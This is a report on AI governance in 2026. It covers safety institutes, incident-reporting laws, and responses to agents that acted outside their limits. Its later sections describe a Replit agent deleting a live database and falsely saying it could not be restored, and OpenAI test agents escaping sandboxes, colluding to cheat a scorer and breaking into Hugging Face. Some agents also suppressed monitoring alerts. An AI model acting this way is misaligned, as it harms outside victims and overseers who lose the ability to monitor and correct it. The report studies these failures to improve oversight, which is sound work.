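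Just after the order, the American government showed how quickly it can act when it chooses. On 12 June it used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5.21 in the afternoon and obliged the company to disable both models for all customers at once. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

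The British institute, the US government and private testers all helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Anthropic did not attribute the later order to any institute's findings, and the letter it received gave no details of the government's concern. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether expert testers prompted the emergency action or other officials took it without them. The government could stop a model within hours, but it had not shown that the people using this power could judge the danger.

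### The international network

The Bletchley summit led to further summits in Seoul, Paris and India. At Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain, and Britain helped set up several of them. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

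The new title is apt because members can share methods more easily than anything else. It is much less clear that they could coordinate in an emergency, since most of them have no power to restrict a model and the largest member now classifies an important part of its testing. The British and American bodies still work together. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety under Britain's presidency in 2027, and has promised that the institute will publish proposed international standards before the group's meeting in Miami.

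### What made the institutes possible

Experience with everyday AI harms does not seem to have produced Britain's institute. The officials who had handled those harms neither asked for it nor supplied its staff. The taskforce came too early to grow out of that experience, before most schools had a settled policy on chatbots. Both governments dropped bias from their institutes' mandates in 2025, and both institutes kept finding flaws in frontier models afterwards, so that ability probably did not depend much on their work on bias.

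The public's experience of ChatGPT is a better explanation. Researchers had warned about advanced AI for years without getting a government institute, but Britain announced its taskforce within months of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI can reasonably count this in favour of gradual release, since a fairly harmless product gave governments a reason to prepare for more dangerous ones. However, ministers needed only to see what the product could do, so the taskforce is not evidence that they learned anything from coping with its harms.

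A model can also serve as a warning without being released to the general public. The administration had resisted almost any check on AI before it changed its policy with the 2026 executive order. An analysis on the legal-commentary site Mondaq attributes the order to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic had given an early version of Mythos only to selected organisations.

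Older institutions contributed a great deal, but they were mostly not the ones that handle everyday AI harms. NIST housed the American institute and brought a tradition of measurement. Security agencies supplied secret knowledge about weapons, which the British founding document gave as a reason why only governments could run some tests. When the British institute's AI agents misbehaved, cybersecurity specialists helped. This resembles public health, where people who had fought similar dangers before were the most useful.

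Some work on advanced AI also helps with present-day harms. The British institute built its tools with advanced AI in mind, and nonprofits now use them for their own tests. In December 2025, attorneys general asked AI companies to let independent experts test chatbots for sycophancy. Those tests would require similar tools and people who know how to use them. The institutes could help if their governments let them work on psychological effects again.

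## What incident-reporting rules catch and miss

Safety institutes look for dangers before a model is released, while incident reports are based on what models actually do. This makes the reports the most direct way for institutions to learn about large harms from small ones. Aviation's reporting system has shown that a minor failure can share a cause with a disaster, and an investigator who finds that cause early can help prevent the disaster.

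Incident reporting can help prevent further harm only if someone notices the event and the event fits a definition that requires them to report it. The report must then reach a body that can act, and that body must share what it learns with others who face the same danger. The definition matters most when a company would rather not report, because its lawyers will check whether the law requires it to. Under current AI laws, a company usually has no duty to report until someone has been hurt.

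### What the law counts as an incident

In the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results. The European Commission's *Article 3* lists them:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
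- serious harm to property or the environment

The item on rights is a partial exception to the need for damage, though the breach must already have happened. An AI system that unlawfully rejects job applicants because of their race has breached their rights even if nobody is injured.

Article 73 of the Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to tell national authorities about a serious incident once they find that their system caused it or probably did. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, they have at most 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two if it has disrupted critical infrastructure. They must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its main rules on high-risk uses.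 Article 55 separately requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission (2025) left that duty out of its draft guidance on Article 73.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, targets catastrophes. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation,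 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident".

| Event | Must developers report it before anyone is hurt? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | No, only if death or injury results |
| A developer loses control of a model | No, only if death or injury results |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | No, only if harm results |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it |

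Only the rule on deception is a pre-harm trigger, meaning that it requires a report of a dangerous event even if no one has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues found no others in their 2026 study comparing SB 53 with the EU AI Act. The deception rule is also narrow, since it would not cover a model that broke out of its test environment without deceiving anyone.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, the 24-hour rule applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents. If thieves copied a model that could help them make a pathogen, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law until somebody was injured, even if the danger was imminent.

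SB 53 also provides some early warning before any harm occurs. The largest developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Because the developers write the summaries and can change the schedule, this is a better way to learn about a growing danger than a sudden one.

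New York's RAISE Act originally had a broader reporting rule. An early version, published by the New York State Senate, covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting in ways no user had requested. These events did not have to hurt anyone, but they had to provide "demonstrable evidence" that critical harm had become more likely. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 kept that test, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025).

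Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after negotiating changes with legislators. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) says the changes, which became law in March 2026, were meant to bring New York's law closer to California's. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, so three of the four now apply only when harm has occurred.

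The change is defensible because companies can comply more easily with one definition than with two, and they might have kept disagreeing about what "demonstrable evidence" meant. But New York dropped a requirement to report stolen weights and failed controls before anyone had tried it.

The state did keep a shorter deadline. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred. The largest developers must also give the state three contacts and pay for the office that handles the reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

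### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules of this kind would pick out the incidents that matter. They drew on AI laws and on reporting rules in health, finance and other fields to design their own framework for deciding which incidents need an international response. It asks eight questions in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how sure is the assessor?
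2. Do existing laws exclude this type of incident, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone take its weights, or did its developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that they should be assessed together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Is it spreading across borders, so that containing it requires countries to cooperate?
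7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

A yes to question 3 or severe harm that crosses borders leads straight to "escalate", which means that countries need to coordinate. Less serious cases and near misses can lead to an "alert", which means sharing information or offering help, and the framework discards all other cases.

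| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexual images of people without their consent, including children | Escalate |
| Large numbers of chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded campaigns that used AI to mass-produce fake news | Escalate |
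| A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| A coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
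| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The coding agent's attack on a maintainer's reputation is the incident most like a loss of control. The agent acted on its own initiative, and nobody identified the underlying model or who was running it. An alert is a fair response to one such attack. But the ranking depends mainly on damage already done, so an early sign of a more serious danger ranked below familiar, widespread harms.

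The framework excluded the ricin case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and because the accused already knew some toxicology. Excluding such cases is sensible for a list of proven AI incidents but riskier for an early-warning system, since investigators will often not know in the first days of a plot what a suspect learned from a chatbot.

The framework excluded the school shooting because AI had not helped cause the attack. But OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations, much as they had allegedly flagged Adam Raine's messages. An early-warning system would need to record that kind of failure too.

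Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, chose the incidents and applied the criteria themselves, and they accept that other assessors might have decided differently. Some of the results seem to depend on judgement. They escalated the state-linked cyberattack immediately, although their summary of question 3 does not mention hacking. They also escalated the deepfakes and the psychological harm for overall severity, although neither reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical definitions. Ten incidents are too few to estimate how many real ones a framework would catch, so the exercise is more useful for showing where assessors have difficulty.

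### Four faults in the current rules

After the exercise, Gomez and colleagues examined the laws as they stood in April 2026 and identified four faults.

The most important gap for catastrophic risks is that the rules require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or discover that its weights are missing, but any injuries will happen somewhere else, while a hospital may see the injuries but not the conversation that led to them. The developer therefore can't tell whether the legal threshold for reporting has been met, and it also has the least to gain from reporting. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result.

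Current laws also assess incidents one at a time. Each fake image from Grok might count as a minor harm, even when the system is producing thousands an hour. EU rules for the financial sector deal with this by making firms add together computer incidents with the same root cause.

Some thresholds are hard to apply because a developer cannot easily tell from its own records when harm to a user's health has become "serious", or whether someone has breached one of the many EU obligations on fundamental rights. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but they are so high that a breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. The EU's financial rules use lower thresholds that firms can measure, such as 100,000 affected clients, an interruption of more than 24 hours, or a cost above €100,000.

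Finally, the rules assume that an incident has a beginning and an end. Some harms are what Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions", which continue at a low level across a large population. Such a harm never appears in officials' reports unless they treat it as a permanent emergency, in which case the alarm soon becomes meaningless.

### Harm with no event, and an event with no victim

Two invented cases show how a rule written for separate, completed harms can miss very different problems.

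In the first case, a company updates its chatbot, which becomes slightly more likely to agree with users' delusions. Over the next few months, several thousand vulnerable people sleep less, quarrel with their families or stop taking their medication. Some would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which. California's law does not cover this, because there is no single incident and encouraging delusions is not one of the types of conduct it lists. The EU definition could cover one person's serious illness, but someone would have to connect that illness to the chatbot, and the company sees only the conversations.

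In the second case, a model gives a customer accurate instructions for making a virus spread more easily. An employee finds the conversation the next morning and closes the account. Nobody is ill, and the model did not deceive its developer. The event fits neither California's definition nor the EU's. A responsible company would call the police, but these rules would not require it to.

Officials need to count many small events to deal with the chatbot, but for the virus they need a rule that lets them act on a single event.

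Public health already has a rule of the second kind. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, or a new type of influenza in people. If health officials waited for 50 deaths before reporting smallpox, they would miss the period when it is easiest to contain.

The rule works partly because the list is short and a laboratory can confirm the disease. A similar rule for AI would be harder to write. Stolen weights would be the easiest trigger to define, since a developer either has good evidence of a theft or does not. Help with a weapon is harder to define, because models answer huge numbers of innocent questions about biology and only a specialist can recognise some of the dangerous ones. Loss of control could mean anything from an agent opening the wrong file to one copying itself onto another company's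 computers. An automatic duty to report would need a narrow definition, or officials would soon have too many reports to read. It would also go further than the smallpox rule, which covers people already harmed, because it would require reports of events that may not have harmed anyone yet.

### Measuring continuing harms against a tolerance

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose a method from finance. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month, so it sets a limit, called a tolerance, and investigates when losses exceed it. Similarly, a chatbot company would report an abnormal change in how often a harm occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects.

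By OpenAI's figure, 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a regulator set a tolerance of 0.08 per cent and the figure rose to 0.10 per cent after a new model came out, an increase of roughly 240,000 people, the company would have to report the change and look for the cause. It would have to do so even if it could not prove that the chatbot had harmed any particular user.

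Companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI counts signs of distress. Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that relying on AI weakens a person's judgement or control over their life. It found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations, though the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The two measures overlap, but they can't be combined or used to compare the companies. Both companies also published one-off studies, whereas a tolerance requires continuous monitoring. Gomez and colleagues therefore put agreed categories first, monitoring second and tolerances last.

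A tolerance can also make existing harm look acceptable. If 560,000 people in possible distress became the normal figure, a company might never have to explain that number unless it rose. A company that searched carefully for distressed users would find more of them than one that hardly looked, so regulators would need to check how companies count as well as the totals they report.

Despite these problems, tolerance monitoring is one of the methods more likely to carry over to catastrophic risks. A developer could use it to track how often its agents ignore restrictions or try to avoid monitoring. If the rate doubled after a change in training, the developer would have a reason to investigate while the failures were still minor. The method would not help with events that must not happen even once, such as the theft of a model that can design a pandemic virus, and these need a rule like the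 one for smallpox.

### What developers have reported so far

Very little information about reported incidents is public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a secure California website where developers and members of the public can report incidents, but the page lists no reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymized annual summary is not due until after 1 January 2027. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and its first summary is due a year later than California's. Nobody outside government can therefore say how many reports developers have filed or whether officials have learned anything from them.

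Other evidence suggests there was plenty to report. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, as described in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. California sued the company two months later, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators the details. These are one side's allegations, and some of the cases may have been trivial. But SB 53 may have required OpenAI to report few or none of them. Even the July break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the law's threshold, according to the state's response in Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first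 rogue AI hacks*.

California's emergency office may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but SB 53 does not require it to warn other developers. Aviation's reporting system, by contrast, warns other airlines. If one company discovered that a common training method made agents evade monitoring, its competitors might learn of it only from a yearly summary, or not at all.

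California is now reconsidering its rules. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). One proposal would require developers to monitor their most capable models for potential serious incidents during training and testing (Сизов, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*, 2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

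More monitoring would help developers notice incidents, but unless the state also changes its definition of an incident, they could detect many more dangerous events without having to report them. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law every year, starting by January 2027. That review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but the department does not have to consider what counts as an incident.

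## Responses to AI agents that acted outside their limits

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as running code or moving files, with little supervision. If an agent violates its instructions in order to finish a task, somebody has to notice, stop it and find out why it did so. People losing control of a much more capable system would have to do the same under worse conditions. Handling agent mishaps should therefore be closer practice for loss of control than handling a chatbot's bad advice, provided people learn from the many cases that no law requires anyone to report.

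### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore it. Lemkin restored the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised within days. The company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones, and worked on a mode that let the agent discuss changes without making them.

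Small failures like this are fairly easy to learn from. The victim noticed quickly, the data was recoverable, and Replit could make the mistake harder to repeat by keeping the agent away from live data, even without knowing why it had ignored its instructions. This is good practice for anyone who runs agents, but it assumes that the agent stays within the environment its developer has assigned to it.

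### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents acted outside their limits during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the agents used an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet.

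According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents got round the controls and reached the internet on 8 July. Over the next few days they found login credentials that other people had left exposed online. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter the company's systems, where they ran their own code and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

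OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model that OpenAI also sells, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, and the experimental model accounted for most of the rest.

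The two reports differ on why the agents joined the attack. OpenAI wrote that they were looking for solutions to the test. METR and Redwood read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and found that the most common reason they gave was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The agents had little need for individual answers, because within four hours they had discovered a general way to cheat. But they mistakenly expected the scorer to reject any agent that had obviously cheated.

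How to prevent this behavior depends on why the agent acted. Hiding the answers better would stop an agent that was looking for them, but might do little to stop one that was trying to influence its own marks. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts, but it is much better evidence than investigators usually have about an intruder.

Some of the behaviour did not fit the usual picture of a rogue AI. Agents deliberately ended their own attempts so that others could learn from the result, rather than trying to preserve themselves. They tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious, according to an excerpt quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

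The test itself made the problem worse, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join in.

The underlying cause lay in training. OpenAI found that a model had sometimes earned a reward by copying a hidden answer or using computer systems it was not supposed to use, and this became more common as training went on. GPT-4o had learned to flatter in much the same way, because OpenAI rewarded users' approval.

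### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet during training | The technical report mentions no action |
| 27 June | Suspicious scanning inside the research network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
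| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, which had crashed | Rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws they had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, the day before, that someone had broken in | Asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Investigated, and on 20 July found the link to Hugging Face and shut down the test |

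This closely matches Howitt's description of a crisis that grows out of a routine emergency. The people who responded on 5 July were good at handling security breaches. They removed the intruder's access, repaired the software and told its maker about the flaw. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not know that the agents had been communicating with one another, or why that mattered. When testing resumed on 7 July, the agents still had the same tendencies, and by the next day they had found another way to communicate.

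Ignoring a near miss can do more damage in AI than in aviation. An aircraft that narrowly misses a mountain is no more likely to hit one on its next flight. But if a model breaks the rules during training and nobody corrects it, it may be rewarded and so become more likely to break them again. The agents that set up the July message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. Responding slowly to one incident can therefore make the next one worse, and counting near misses afterwards will not undo what the model has learned.

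Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. While it was investigating, leading commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Notes by Lex's *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident* (2026), Hugging Face used a freely downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. A government response team could meet the same refusals in an emergency, so it would be sensible to arrange access to suitable models beforehand.

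Shutting the agents down was also slower than one might expect. OpenAI began stopping the test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of experimental models. On 29 July they found another version still running. They had missed it because OpenAI did not have a complete list of where its own models were in use, not because the agents were hiding it.

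### Who investigated, and on what terms

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, and their report disclosed information that OpenAI's did not. But their investigation was small. According to METR's introduction, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They saw about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for reform. Only OpenAI's report covers the whole period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

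So the outside investigators could explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them. The reasons for that failure are at least as important for judging whether the company could handle a larger emergency. A reader on LessWrong compared the arrangement unfavourably with the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes. The board can investigate without an airline's invitation, and the airline cannot choose which week the board examines. The reader thought legislators should consider similar powers for serious AI incidents if companies would not grant them voluntarily.

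METR has asked for a more regular process, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It recommends that companies log all incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones to find the motive behind the behaviour and how training produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so investigators could compare many cases. Finding the same cause at three companies would teach them far more than studying a single break-in in detail.

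In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, and covers some of what the July investigation left out. The assessors can start before anything has gone wrong, but they still depend on OpenAI's agreement.

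### OpenAI's pauses and reforms

OpenAI first strengthened the environment in which it tests models. It tightened the limits on internet access and made its existing layers of protection stronger and more independent, so that an agent that got past one should still face the others. It also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to research and testing, where it had previously paid less attention. The run on 27 June had continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the new rules, a serious alert should reach staff within 30 minutes at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

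After the incident, OpenAI also introduced a test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In early results, the rate was more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is reassuring for customers, but less so about OpenAI's own laboratory, where the strongest models run first and often without those protections.

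OpenAI has also used past failures to test a new monitoring system, by replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, a model found that a resource had disappeared, began exploring other computers, and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. The incident involving Hugging Face began in much the same way, with an agent looking for a file it could not reach, so the severity of a failure at the time may be a poor guide to whether it deserves attention.

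The August reforms did not prevent another escape. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and on 20 September a research model found a gap in the controls around a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and after the September escape it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

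During this second pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence had also made the July agents troublesome, and OpenAI had evidently learned to treat it as a possible danger as well as a selling point.

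Other changes followed over the autumn:

- In September OpenAI introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.
- OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Nuclear power and aviation already use them, and OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet make its own as rigorous.
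- In November OpenAI's *Safety* news page announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads.
- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. The system automatically stops a job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet anyway, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

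A fast halt would have made little difference in July. Twelve days passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the shutdown because nobody in charge knew there was anything to stop. The automatic stop and the monitoring are therefore more important than the 35-second halt. OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

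That calculation applies to agents that openly recorded what they were doing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported two later findings by OpenAI that California cites in its lawsuit. In October the company said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later its researchers found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The models OpenAI has to supervise are therefore changing while it learns quickly from its failures.

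### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic initially argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its own models had also broken into other organisations' computers during tests that summer.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

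If Amodei's account is right, the delay is unusual because nearly every other response in this story followed a failure, and it shows that a company can accept some commercial cost before one happens. However, the delay may not gain much time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research while the training is delayed, and its competitors have not agreed to wait.

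Six weeks of security work could be valuable even if the forecast is right and the delay barely changes when dangerous models arrive. A company that has postponed a training run once also knows whom to consult and what it loses by waiting, and may find it easier to postpone another in an emergency. But a voluntary pause by one developer is weak preparation for a situation in which several would have to stop at once.

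### Whether anyone had to report it

OpenAI told the public about the break-in on 21 July, the day after it discovered the connection. It seems to have done so voluntarily. California says the event did not meet the threshold in its AI safety law, under which a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

The law's rule on deception, which requires no injury, might still have been relevant, because the agents tried to mislead the automatic scorer. But the rule concerns models that deceive their developer, and a company's lawyers could reasonably argue that misleading a scorer is not the same as misleading the company. METR's finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive people would support that argument.

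In Europe, lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is only testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European laws, applies mainly to models it has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. What happened in July fits that description fairly well, but OpenAI wrote the framework itself, so it does not settle what the law requires of the company.

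Data breach laws may have required Hugging Face to notify people, depending on what was in the five datasets. Officials would have learned from such a notice that someone had taken data, but not that hundreds of agents had worked together to take it.

### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general could act after the event without a reporting duty. By mid-October, several had sued OpenAI or demanded answers, and the Federal Trade Commission had sent subpoenas. California announced its own investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

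The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to investigators with the 27 it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. METR's records support OpenAI's point that the problem is widespread, but that would not excuse misleading anyone about it.

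California relies on two kinds of law. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. There are two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which OpenAI would hardly notice. A court could instead count every customer whom the company misled, and the sum would then be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

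The public nuisance claim may be more useful for preventing a catastrophe. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares, such as safety, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. California therefore does not have to find an injured person for each risk, and the judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. If the claim succeeds, it would partly fill the gap left by the state's AI safety law.

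However, courts have little experience applying this old doctrine to an AI laboratory. A judge would have to decide which safeguards are adequate in a field where the developer's own staff changed their minds several times in four months. Like Florida's lawsuit, this one uses OpenAI's published findings against the company, which may discourage other developers from being open.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* draws on the Hugging Face incident and proposes that governments require developers, and the companies that host or use their models, to secure the systems they control. Such a rule would apply before an incident, which neither the lawsuit nor the subpoenas could do in July.

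### How close this was to a loss of control

The break-in is much better practice for responding to a loss of control than anything that schools, banks or companion-chatbot regulators have dealt with. The agents had learned in training to get results by means their developer had not intended, which is the kind of cause researchers worry about in more capable systems. People had to detect behaviour that nobody had asked for, stop it on many computers, reconstruct it afterwards and deal with a victim outside the company. In response, OpenAI changed its training, monitoring and testing, all of which a developer would need to contain a more dangerous model.

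The agents were still fairly easy to stop once OpenAI had noticed them. They depended on its computers, and neither report describes a serious attempt to resist being shut down. They were trying to pass a test, so they had no reason to carry on after it ended. A system with a longer-lasting aim might copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. OpenAI took nine days to find every running version of a model family on its own premises, which suggests that finding copies elsewhere would be hard.

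OpenAI also held most of the evidence. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not the reasoning behind it, and METR saw only what OpenAI agreed to show it. In a fast-moving emergency, a government would need the developer's records within hours. It would have to trust the developer to find and interpret them, perhaps with help from models like the one that had escaped.

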